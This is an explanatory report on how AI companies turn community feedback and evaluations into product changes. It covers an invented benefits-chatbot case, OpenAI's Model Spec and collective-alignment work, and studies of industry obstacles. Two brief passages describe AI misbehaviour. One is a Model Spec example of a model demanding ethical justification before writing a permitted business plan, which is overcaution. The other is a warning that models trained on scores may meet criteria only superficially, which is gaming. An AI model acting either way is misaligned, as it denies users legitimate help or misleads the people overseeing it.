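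OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced in October a downloadable dataset on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work. Researchers can use it to compare countries and follow changes over time, but OpenAI chose the categories, which describe tasks and don't show whether anything went wrong.

An outside body that collects reports also needs to know what share of users each group makes up, because otherwise nobody can tell whether 25 reports out of 100 from one group is a lot. A company could publish these shares for groups it already records, such as users in each country, without releasing any conversations.

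## Turning findings into guidance for product teams

Reports, ratings and test results improve a product only after someone decides what to change. Outside input easily gets lost at this step, even when the product team wants to use it.

### Why results often lead nowhere

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 designers, engineers, data scientists, researchers and marketers between February and May 2025. Their companies ranged from tiny start-ups to some of the largest in the United States. Most interviewees built products on other companies' language models. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, and 15 described working with domain experts. But 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the paper calls the results-actionability gap.

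Community feedback can be hard to turn into product changes, partly because people describe their overall impression of a system and engineers can only change specific parts of it. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it "really patronizing". The team hadn't noticed this and took it seriously, but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

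Numbers can be just as unhelpful. One practitioner said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it. The cause could be the model, the wording of its instructions, the documents the software looks up, the setting that controls randomness, or a combination of these. Another practitioner's team had chosen to measure groundedness, meaning how well the answers are supported by the customer's documents, partly because its members objected to it least. When the practitioner asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best suggestion was to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product.

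Product teams are least likely to act on findings that arrive late in development. One practitioner summed up the usual response as "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." After launch, nobody wanted to invest in fixing the known faults.

Van der Maden and colleagues make three recommendations, based on the more successful teams and earlier research. Teams should decide before building how each component is likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could adjust. They should keep a log of what they learn, and ask experts to explain why an answer is bad instead of only marking it wrong. One team said such records had saved it weeks. Finally, teams should change one thing at a time, noting the date, the effect and whether they kept the change.

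This is sensible advice, but it relies on practitioners' own accounts, and the study didn't compare the products of teams that followed it with those of teams that didn't. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a fault caused by two parts interacting. If single changes don't reveal the fault, the team should try changing two parts at once.

### From a complaint to a tested change

Findings are less likely to get lost if the team follows a fixed procedure. The following example is invented, including its figures and quotations. A company runs a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a housing benefit. By law, applicants qualify if their average income over the past three months is below £1,200 a month. The company invites 12 people with irregular incomes, such as delivery riders and seasonal workers, to try the chatbot with two welfare advisers.

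The organisers begin by recording what participants say in their own words, together with the conversation that prompted it. For example, a delivery rider says, "Last month was my best this year. It told me not to bother applying." The rider earned £1,500 last month but only £700 and £800 in the two months before. The average over the three months is £1,000, so the rider qualifies. If the organisers had written only "user unhappy with result", an engineer could not have worked out what went wrong.

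Next, the organisers state the failure so that an engineer can reproduce it: "When a user's income varies, the chatbot bases its verdict on the latest month instead of the three-month average, so it can tell people who qualify that they don't." They read this back to the rider, who confirms that they have understood the problem.

Participants then rate severity from 1 to 4. A fault scores 1 if it annoys people, 2 if it wastes their time, 3 if it makes them lose money or rights that they can recover only with help, and 4 if nobody can undo the harm. Nine participants choose 3 and three choose 4, so the median is 3.

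To find out how common the fault is, the advisers read a random sample of 500 conversations about eligibility. In 30 of them (6%), the chatbot judged someone with an irregular income by a single month's earnings. At that rate, the fault would affect about 1,200 of the 20,000 eligibility conversations each month, with a margin of error of about 400. The true number is probably higher, because the chatbot doesn't ask whether income varies and many users won't mention it.

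The company reports severity and reach separately and requires a tested repair for any fault with a severity of 3 or more, however rare. Multiplying the two figures into one priority score would rank an annoyance (severity 1) in 30% of conversations, at 0.30, above an irreversible harm (severity 4) in 1% of them, at 0.04. The severity scale only puts harms in order, so it gives no basis for treating an irreversible harm as exactly four times as bad as an annoyance.

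Unlike the rest, the three participants who chose 4 had each once received a benefit by mistake and had to repay it, and one lost a home over the debt. They want the chatbot to stop giving verdicts and send people to an adviser. The other nine disagree, because the wait for an adviser is six weeks. A summary of the majority view would leave out the danger of a wrong "yes". The organisers record both positions with their reasons, and the team decides to count wrong "yes" answers separately.

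The team has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. It runs 20 trial conversations in which the user states all three months' income at the start, and the chatbot gives the right verdict every time. So the model can apply the rule, and the fault is that it doesn't ask for the figures.

| Remedy | When it is suitable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model lacks knowledge or has learned a bad habit, and the team can retrain it | Unnecessary, because the model can already apply the rule |
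| Model instructions | The model can do the right thing but doesn't do it by default | Tell it to ask for three months' income before giving a verdict |
| Interface | Users need help to supply or check information | Add a form with a box for each month |
| Warning | Users can avoid the harm once they know about it | Weak, because people who hear that they don't qualify may stop reading |
| Not shipping | The harm is serious and nothing else works well enough | Switch off verdicts until the chatbot passes a test |

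The team decides to try new instructions first and add the form only if they aren't enough. The team, advisers and participants write 100 test conversations with users whose income varies from month to month, half of whom qualify. In at least 95 of these, the chatbot must ask for three months' income and correctly decide whether the user qualifies. It can wrongly tell at most one user that they qualify. Another 40 conversations with users on steady incomes check that the change doesn't break anything else. The engineers use separate conversations while developing the change so they can't tune the chatbot to the test.

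The guidance document names the head of conversation design as the owner and sets a deadline of 1 March. If the chatbot hasn't passed by then, it will stop giving verdicts to people with irregular incomes. Agreeing on this in advance keeps the team from being left without an answer, as the practitioner who asked about a groundedness score of 0.5 was.

The original chatbot passes 41 of the 100 conversations. With new instructions it passes 88, which isn't enough. When the form is added as well, it passes 97 and gives one wrong "yes". In the conversations with people on steady incomes, it passes 39 of 40 both before and after the repair.

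The chatbot has met the threshold, but this doesn't prove that it is right at least 95% of the time. Even if the test conversations were a random sample of real ones, three failures in 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the team could allow only one failure in 100.

Finally, the company reports back to participants, ideally while it can still correct mistakes. When they try the new version before release, a seasonal worker finds that the form won't accept a zero for a month without work. The test had missed this because everyone in it earned something every month. The team fixes the form and adds ten conversations with a zero month to the test, and the chatbot passes them all. The team then writes to all 12 participants to explain what it changed and why it kept the verdicts, which three of them had asked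 it to remove. A month after release, the advisers read another 500 conversations and find six verdicts based on a single month, down from 30.

### A poor guidance document and a good one

The table shows two ways of writing up the same finding from the invented example.

| | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The chatbot lacks empathy for gig workers | If income varies, the chatbot uses the latest month instead of the three-month average |
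| Evidence | Several participants raised concerns | The rider's conversation and comment; 30 cases in 500 sampled conversations |
| Severity and reach | High | 3 out of 4; about 1,200 conversations a month |
| Disagreement | Not mentioned | Three of 12 chose 4 and want no verdicts, because a wrong "yes" can lead to debt |
| Change | Make the chatbot more inclusive | Ask for three months' income before any verdict, and add a form if needed |
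| Test | Monitor user feedback | At least 95 of 100 test conversations correct, with at most one wrong "yes" |
| Owner and date | Product team, next quarter | Head of conversation design, 1 March |
| If the test fails | Not mentioned | Switch off verdicts for people with irregular incomes |

The poor version is not exactly false, but an engineer could follow it by adding a sympathetic sentence to each refusal. The team could then honestly report that it had acted on the advice, even though the rider would still not apply.

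Good guidance also includes an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same request. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such examples usually involve hard requests close to the boundary between right and wrong behaviour.

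Easy examples teach much less. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples in the Spec's October 2026 revision had overdetermined answers and didn't show what to do in difficult cases. For the benefits chatbot, a useful example would be someone with a steady part-time job and occasional freelance work, because the chatbot could easily treat the steady wage as the person's whole income.

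### How Google and OpenAI have done it

Google's *Building trust with community-informed AI evaluation*, a beginner session at the company's 2024 developer conference, promised developers practical steps, a taxonomy and datasets for bringing community feedback into evaluation. A taxonomy, or set of named categories, lets a team combine comments from different groups, and datasets can then supply test inputs for each category. Comments that don't fit any category can get lost, so someone should read those separately. The session was only an introduction, so it isn't evidence that the method improves products.

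OpenAI has documented a fuller attempt, in which it used public opinion to change its Model Spec. In February 2025, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour. For *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

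Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed five to 20 invented requests on subjects where people could reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer, and they could add criteria of their own. GPT-4o had written one of the answers, and the other three represented different opinions about how a model should respond.

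OpenAI then gave the same answers to a reasoning model, which ranked them according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. It also depends on the model that did the ranking, since another model might apply the same rule differently.

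The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the participants' views and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the written explanations supported those changes. In the other, a model drafted the changes and kept those that brought its own Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as that participants would want an answer to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated method can handle far more responses, but it can select wording that happens to suit the ranking model.

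OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy and practical constraints. The table gives the best-documented decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the politician, party or topic, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted for the next version | The old wording was open to interpretation |
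| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but needed more research and safeguards |

Publishing the refusals with reasons and releasing the data are both good practice. But OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't show the final proposals to participants, so it may have misunderstood what they meant. Reading proposals back to participants, as the organisers did with the rider, would have been an easy way to check at least some of them.

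Participants also judged each answer in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people supporting erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, which were the two main objections of the company's well-being council in January 2026. The survey could show that many people liked the idea, but not whether they would still like it after hearing the risks.

OpenAI announced its "adult mode" only two months after deferring the proposal. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how its chief executive defended the decision against critics. The company shelved the feature the following March because it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT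 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September. A deferred proposal needs an owner and a date, just as an adopted one does, and a list of what the company has to learn before it decides.

OpenAI has kept changing the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the public feedback methods it was investing in. It also released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, which helps show where a model's behaviour departs from them.

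In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the spec around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. In a rewrite this large, a sentence that outsiders asked for can disappear without anyone noticing. Companies should record which passages came from outside input and check for them after every revision.

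### What is lost when a story becomes a metric

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used the same participants' criteria to build a scoring method. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released 986 of the invented requests in *CoVal*, along with about 15,000 criteria, some written by the researchers' software and others by participants. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (something a model should avoid) to 10 (something it should do).

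The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should explain the relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. Here, they are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Both criteria about religion are left out, so someone who saw only the core version wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about whether to discuss it.

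The researchers tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the requests, ranked by 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the group as a whole preferred the one with the higher score. It did 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core version, which leaves out most of the criteria. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

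The missing criteria may still be important, because the test measured how well a score predicts the group's overall ranking, and a minority's wishes have little effect on that. Individual people chose the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also warn that training a model to raise its score may produce long answers that meet the criteria only superficially, and they recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research.

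A metric can also leave out part of a single person's complaint. The rider complained about being discouraged from applying, but the test counts correct verdicts. If the new form were so tedious that half of users gave up, the result would still be 97 out of 100, because people who give up never receive a verdict. The team could track how many users abandon the form, but would think to do so only if someone remembered why the rider had complained.

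The definition of a failure can change when a user's story is turned into a metric. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues watched people try out a voice assistant. When it did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. A test written by the technical staff alone would have counted the response as an error.

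Teams still need metrics, because nobody can reread every account each time a model changes, and an old fault can return in a new version. They should store the original account with the test, so that anyone who wants to change the threshold has to read it first. Community members should also read a sample of the conversations that passed, since nobody else will look at those.

### When to redesign or drop a feature

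Some complaints are about what a feature does, not how well it does it. Organisers can find out by asking participants whether they would still object if the system never made a mistake. The rider would not, so fixing the system makes sense. But greater accuracy wouldn't have addressed the Google roundtable's objection to collecting demographic data, so an accuracy target would be the wrong response to objections like that one.

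A redesign is also worth considering when repairs keep falling short for the same reason. Suppose the benefits chatbot's three remaining failures all occurred because it didn't recognise that the user's income varied, and so never showed the form. The team could keep trying to make the chatbot better at recognising varying incomes, or it could show the form to everyone. Ordinary software could then calculate the average and apply the income limit. People with steady incomes would have to answer a few extra questions.

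This differs from starting over, which some practitioners described. One said that it was sometimes "just easier to redo the whole thing" when the team couldn't find the cause of a problem. A team that rebuilds without knowing the cause may repeat the fault, so it should at least run the old test conversations on the new version.

A company should drop a feature if the harm is serious, no repair passes the test and people have a safer way to get what they need. A warning doesn't make up for a failed test, because users would still have to catch an error that the company couldn't prevent. In the benefits example, the company could stop the chatbot from giving verdicts but keep it for explaining the rules and preparing an application. The three participants who feared debt had asked for much the same thing. The other nine could then fairly complain about the six-week wait for an adviser, so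 the company should also weigh the harm of that delay before it decides.

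## Why companies struggle to adopt it

Even when real teams want to involve outsiders, they often lack willing participants, time to test their repairs or a manager responsible for the result. The team in the invented example of a benefits chatbot had all three. The best evidence on what stops real teams comes from a small set of interviews at AI companies and a much larger review of research on responsible AI work.

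### Two studies of the industry

Groves and colleagues, who worked at a British research institute that takes no money from technology companies, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms. The other three were specialists in public participation, two at universities and one at a non-profit. Each interview lasted an hour and covered what the person thought participation was for, which methods they had used and whether their organisation was likely to pay for such work.

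The people Groves and colleagues interviewed approved of participation, some because they thought it did good and others because it could help a company build products that more people want. But when asked which methods they had used, most listed methods they had only heard of. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders, usually domain experts, about a product's design or usability. The researchers had chosen most of the interviewees for their interest in the subject, so the interviewees would probably have known about other projects at their companies. The researchers conclude that there were most likely few such projects.

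The researchers sent 47 personal invitations. Twelve people declined, a couple because of burnout, and three participants didn't allow the researchers to quote them. All the participants worked in North America or Europe. Such a small study can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies covered fairness, privacy, safety and related subjects, so outside participation is only part of the review. It found some progress in involving users. Before 2022, practitioners recognised that they should do this, but there was little evidence that they did. Since 2023, more studies have described companies that ask users to look for faults or clinicians to check medical tools. Companies still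 tend to involve users only after the main features are final, and engineers often hear users' views only through a user researcher.

The evidence behind the review has limits. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most studies examined older predictive systems instead of generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review calls for research inside frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, because their speed and internal politics may differ from those of established technology firms. All nine of the review's authors had published studies that qualified for it, and five work at Microsoft.

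Interviews also record what practitioners believe is stopping them. Someone who blames the budget may be right, or may be repeating a manager's explanation. But the review describes many of the same obstacles without citing the interviews by Groves and colleagues, so the two works are separate evidence for those obstacles.

### Cost and slow recruitment

Companies have to spend money on participation before they get anything from it. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that a company has to invest in a relationship with people before it needs something from them. Recruiting participants can also take longer than a product team's release cycle. If a team releases a new version every six weeks and needs eight weeks to recruit participants, it can't hear from them before the release it wanted to ask about.

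Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which teams tried to involve domain experts in evaluating a model and failed. The teams were keen, but the experts weren't available when needed and the recruitment budget was too small. In other studies, physicians and pharmacists seldom had time for more than one session. Start-ups are even less able to do this work, because they may run out of money before a slow evaluation brings any benefit.

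Many practitioners also lack the skills. Several of those interviewed in 2022 and 2023 pointed out that few people in their position have a background in social science or experience working with community groups. One was interested in doing more but expected their company to put other research first, such as making language models more truthful.

The usual proposal is a dedicated budget and a continuing programme, so that teams don't have to recruit a new panel each time. This would reduce the delay, since an existing panel can meet within a release cycle. Deng and colleagues recommend this approach but don't compare companies that have such a budget with companies that don't. Someone outside the product team should control the budget, or the team may spend it on engineering when a deadline approaches.

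Companies could also share the cost. Many of the practitioners who spoke to Groves and colleagues wanted the industry to pool resources and develop better methods together. An intermediary that serves several companies can maintain relationships with communities between projects, which a small company can't afford to do alone. Karya, the Indian organisation that recruited Samiksha's data workers, already works with both Microsoft and Anthropic. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that it is cheaper or leads to better products. An intermediary that depends on a few large clients may also hesitate to give them bad news.

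### No team owns the work

In the companies that Groves and colleagues studied, people often didn't know who was responsible for participation. Projects tended to start when a team ran into a particular design problem, and overworked staff had no time to find colleagues who had run a similar project before. Several teams in a large company could therefore each have to learn the same lesson.

Ethics staff and user researchers are the people most likely to know how to work with outsiders, but they seldom choose which outsiders to invite. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI, most of them in Europe, and interviews with ten. When asked who decides whom to involve, 44% of survey respondents named the developers, 35% senior executives and 35% the company's lawyers. Only 14% named a person responsible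 for ethics, and 9% a user researcher.

Since 2023, more companies have created specialised jobs in responsible AI, but their teams are often understaffed. Deng and colleagues recommend making a named person responsible for the results and giving that person staff, a budget and a way to take disputes to senior management.

Some organisations have gone further and set up a board to review algorithms. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations in the summer of 2023. Eight of them described such a board. Both boards in finance and three of the four in health could stop a system. The other three, including the one at a technology organisation, could only comment.

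A board can approve systems quickly. One interviewee in finance said that low-risk systems could get approval almost at once, and complex ones in two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, however, approval could take more than a year.

Most board members were specialists such as privacy officers, clinicians and statisticians. Only the government board explicitly included representatives of non-profit organisations. A review board by itself therefore doesn't give communities influence, but it can require a team to show whom it consulted and what it did about their concerns.

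There is little evidence on how well the boards work. Some counted their reviews and approvals, but nobody could say what number would mean success. A board may find few faults because it is careless, or because developers are more careful when they expect a review.

Ten of the 17 interviewees said that responsible AI work succeeds when it fits into an organisation's existing controls, and six mentioned support from leaders. This is a reason to add outside input to an existing launch review instead of creating a separate process. Deng and colleagues recommend the same, because teams under pressure easily drop a parallel process. But by launch, a team that has consulted nobody can do little more than hold a hurried workshop, so the company should also ask about outside input when it approves the project.

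### Little reward, and unwelcome answers

Managers rarely notice the harm that good evaluation prevents. One interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that responsible AI staff are often among the first to lose their jobs, because companies judge them by measures designed for people who write code. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a conflict between this work and profit.

Bad publicity may not persuade companies to adopt community-based evaluation. A practitioner at a large company told Groves and colleagues that five years of critical headlines about the industry had not affected the share price or revenue. Another interviewee thought that leading participation work put a person at odds with the rest of the company.

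Even a company that pays for participation may not want the results. The practitioner who mentioned the headlines also recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues add that good funding and support can create pressure to produce the answer the company wants, so a larger budget wouldn't necessarily have helped.

A technical employee told Kallina and colleagues about similar pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Seven of their ten interviewees said that outside input could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about a product. Two accounts of direct pressure are too few to show how common it is, but it arises because the person who runs the evaluation often reports to someone whose plans the results might upset.

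Organisers can have legitimate reasons to ask participants again, for example if they misunderstood the question. To distinguish these from pressure, organisers can write down the questions, the number of participants and the planned decision before the first session. They should also send the results of every round to someone outside the product team, so that nobody can quietly replace the first round's results with the second's.

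Employers can also change what they reward. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now count good documentation of model evaluations towards an employee's performance targets, and that this keeps people doing it even though it is tedious. A company could treat outside input the same way. It should reward staff for resolving the problems that participants find, because a target for the number of workshops would mostly encourage staff to hold more workshops, whether or not they fixed the problems raised.

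Customers can provide another incentive. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. But the people who buy a system may not be the people it affects, as when an employer buys software that makes decisions about job applicants. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 58% of respondents had involved typical users of their system. Although 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public.

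Customer demand would help job applicants only if employers asked on their behalf. A public body buying software could do this by making evidence of consultation a condition of the contract. Affected people can also put pressure on a company from outside. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Ajmani et al., 2026) points out that collective action can lead to bans or compulsory oversight, and may contribute to a decision to abandon a system. These risks give a company a financial reason to hear objections early.

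### What developers choose to report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, show how similar incentives affect what developers publish. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
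- sensitive content
- unequal performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of data workers and content moderators

A report scored 0 on a subject if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough information about the method to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison favours outside evaluators because the researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for each subject it didn't mention. The scores also measure detail, not whether an evaluation was sound or whether any community took part.

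Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact has fallen since late 2023. Developers had published this information before, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the decline.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the political climate had led the company to play down its work on bias. Sensitive content received more attention, partly because it is easier to define and partly because an offensive answer can embarrass a business customer.

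Outside evaluators can test a model for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its training data, in which countries and for what pay. Just 8% of developers' release reports mentioned this work.

Reuel and colleagues propose standard reporting templates and legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith. A template would make omissions easier to see. Legal protection might reduce the fear of publishing bad results, but it would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a serious fault by describing it in a report. Companies also have to avoid giving away trade secrets when they publish. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues worried that even describing a company's participation methods might reveal intellectual property.

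### Privacy rules and unfinished features

Outsiders need information to evaluate an AI system, and companies often have good reasons not to share it. In every study of responsible AI in healthcare that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers had trouble sharing internal data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance rules. A doctor asked to explain why a model misjudged a patient may therefore be unable to see the patient's record.

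The review recommends working out lawful data-sharing procedures in advance so that each project doesn't need a new legal negotiation. For questions that don't need real data, clinicians can invent cases based on their experience, as OpenAI's physicians did for HealthBench, and check whether the model handles them safely. Invented cases won't reveal errors caused by the way a particular hospital keeps its records, so the company still needs a few approved reviewers who can see the real records.

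Managers fear that an unfinished feature might leak or harm the people who test it. Practitioners who want to invite users to attack a system often don't know who has to approve this or what protection the users need. Outsiders have little left to influence if the company waits until the product is ready, though waiting seems safer.

In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. None described choosing a system's purpose together with its intended users or other affected people, and only three had used outside input to check whether a purpose management had chosen was worth pursuing.

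Deng and colleagues suggest vetted expert panels and organised red-teaming programmes, which let a company get approval and set up safeguards once for many sessions. A company can also ask its earliest questions without revealing anything confidential. For example, it can ask tenants how they find out about repairs and whether they would want a chatbot to handle complaints. Only the smaller group that tests the prototype would then need to sign confidentiality agreements.

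### Limits on demographic data

A company that doesn't know which of its users are disabled can't invite them to test its product, and may not be able to tell whether the product works worse for them. Laws and company policies restrict the collection of such information, which could expose people to discrimination if it leaked. Deng and colleagues found that these restrictions, and the difficulty of reaching particular groups, made it hard for many companies to recruit participants from marginalised communities. All 12 practitioners in the earlier study of user audits had met the same problem, and one couldn't get approval for tests with marginalised groups without already having data on them.

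A civil-society organisation can invite its own members to test the product. Members describe their backgrounds to the organisation, which gives the company only the results and group totals, so the company never has to hold a list of disabled users. Even totals can identify someone in a very small group, so the organisation should combine categories or describe the findings in words.

### Systems with no clear context

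People can give useful advice about a tool that reads letters aloud because they can imagine using it. They find it much harder to say what a general-purpose model should do, since the same model may write poems, screen job applications and answer medical questions. Five of the people who spoke to Groves and colleagues raised this difficulty or worried that the technology was developing too fast for the public to follow.

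One practitioner had worked on a project that brought members of the public together to discuss the possible benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't think it had a useful effect. Another practitioner, who had worked in a product team, found that a product's goals led to much clearer feedback.

The first of these interviewees suggested starting with a specific technology and then moving to its wider effects. Later projects have done something similar. Samiksha began with health advice in three Indian languages, and OpenAI asked its clinicians about conversations with people in distress, although the models in both cases had many other uses.

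Somebody has to choose which uses of the model to examine, and a company choosing alone may pick the most profitable ones. Usage data can show which uses are common, and user reports can show what is going wrong. Neither will reveal uses that haven't started yet, so the company should choose again when the model gains new abilities.

Some people have a stake in a general-purpose model no matter how it is used. One practitioner argued that people who posted pictures online in 2007 should have a say because they couldn't have known that a company would train a model on those pictures. A company can ask artists or photographers about the use of their work without first listing everything the model might do.

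### Responsibility split between suppliers

Suppose a clinic uses software that writes notes from recorded appointments. A small firm sells the software, which relies on a language model from a large laboratory. Patients tell the clinic that the notes often confuse two medicines with similar names. The clinic can't repair the software, so it can only pass the complaints on. The firm can add a check, but only the laboratory could retrain the model, and it may never hear about the complaints.

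Deng and colleagues describe the division between companies that build models and companies that build applications as a growing obstacle. The model builder may have no access to data about real use, and the application builder may not know why the model behaves as it does. A firm that wants to check its system for bias may find that another organisation holds the personal data it needs. In their review, Deng and colleagues found few studies of the problem, but they expect it to become more important as the industry moves towards generative AI.

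The proposed remedy is for organisations to agree on how to pass findings to each other. In the example, the clinic's contract could oblige the software firm to investigate confirmed reports within a fixed period and to report faults in the model to the laboratory. The laboratory would need someone to receive these reports and a duty to reply. A small firm has little power to demand this from a large supplier, so an industry standard or a group of customers acting together would probably achieve more.

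A large laboratory can also test its model with outsiders before any customer builds on it. Deng and colleagues cite evaluations by outside organisations at OpenAI and Anthropic as early examples. They warn that these evaluations aren't truly independent when the company pays for them, chooses what to assess and sets the terms. Testing the model alone can't replace testing the finished product, because the clinic's patients never use the model directly.

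### What the law and standards ask for

Practitioners often use regulation to win arguments inside their companies. According to Deng and colleagues, even a law that isn't yet in force can persuade executives to hire staff and write policies. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some kind of regulation to encourage participation. Two suggested learning from the US process for approving medical devices, which involves patients. One expected companies to look for ways around any rules.

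Existing rules give the argument only limited support. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions "promotion of stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems. The phrase appears in the chapter on codes of conduct, which companies follow voluntarily. The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Its introductory text suggests, but does not require, that they involve representatives of affected groups. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

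NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends that organisations collect and act on feedback from people outside the team that built a system, and that they consult affected communities where the risk warrants it. Two studies in the review found companies building frameworks of this kind into their own procedures. A responsible AI team can cite the framework in a budget request, but a manager can still refuse the request.

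The survey by Kallina and colleagues compared 58 systems for regulated industries with 62 for other industries, which gives a rough indication of what difference regulation makes.

| Who took part in development | Regulated industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| The company's legal or compliance team | 59% | 29% |
| Outside risk assessors | 17% | 2% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 17% | 5% |
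| The general public | 3% | 5% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant after the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made. The industries differ in other ways too, so regulation may not be the cause. But it is a plausible one, because a law that requires a company to manage its legal risk gives it a reason to hire lawyers and assessors, and no particular reason to invite the public.

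Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of development. The company would have to report how it chose the system's purpose and what part affected communities played in the choice. This would address the problem of involving communities too late, which a review at launch can't do.

A badly designed requirement could make matters worse. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which companies set up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They cite research which found that employers responded to vague duties in American anti-discrimination law by creating formal procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of good conduct. A duty to "consult stakeholders" could have the same result, since one short meeting would satisfy it. Deng and colleagues instead favour rules that require companies to justify their decisions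 and show how they acted on the risks they found. A regulator could then check a company's written answers to participants' concerns against the product.

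## Telling whether participation made a difference

A company that says it consulted a community may publish the number of participants and sessions. These figures show how much work it did, but not whether the work changed anything. A regulator, customer or journalist who wants to know has to ask for other evidence.

### What to ask for

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision was open? | A document from before the first session that names the decision and who would make it | The company had already settled the product's purpose and main features |
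| What did participants say? | Their own words, or a summary they have checked, including disagreements | A few friendly quotations |
| What changed? | A list that links each change to the comment behind it | "Feedback informed our approach" |
| What did the company refuse, and why? | Each refusal, with a reason and the name of the person who decided | No refusals |
| Did the fault return? | Results of the same test before the change, after it and on later versions | One test, soon after the repair |
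| Would participants take part again? | Answers collected by someone outside the company, including from people who dropped out | Praise from a participant the company chose |

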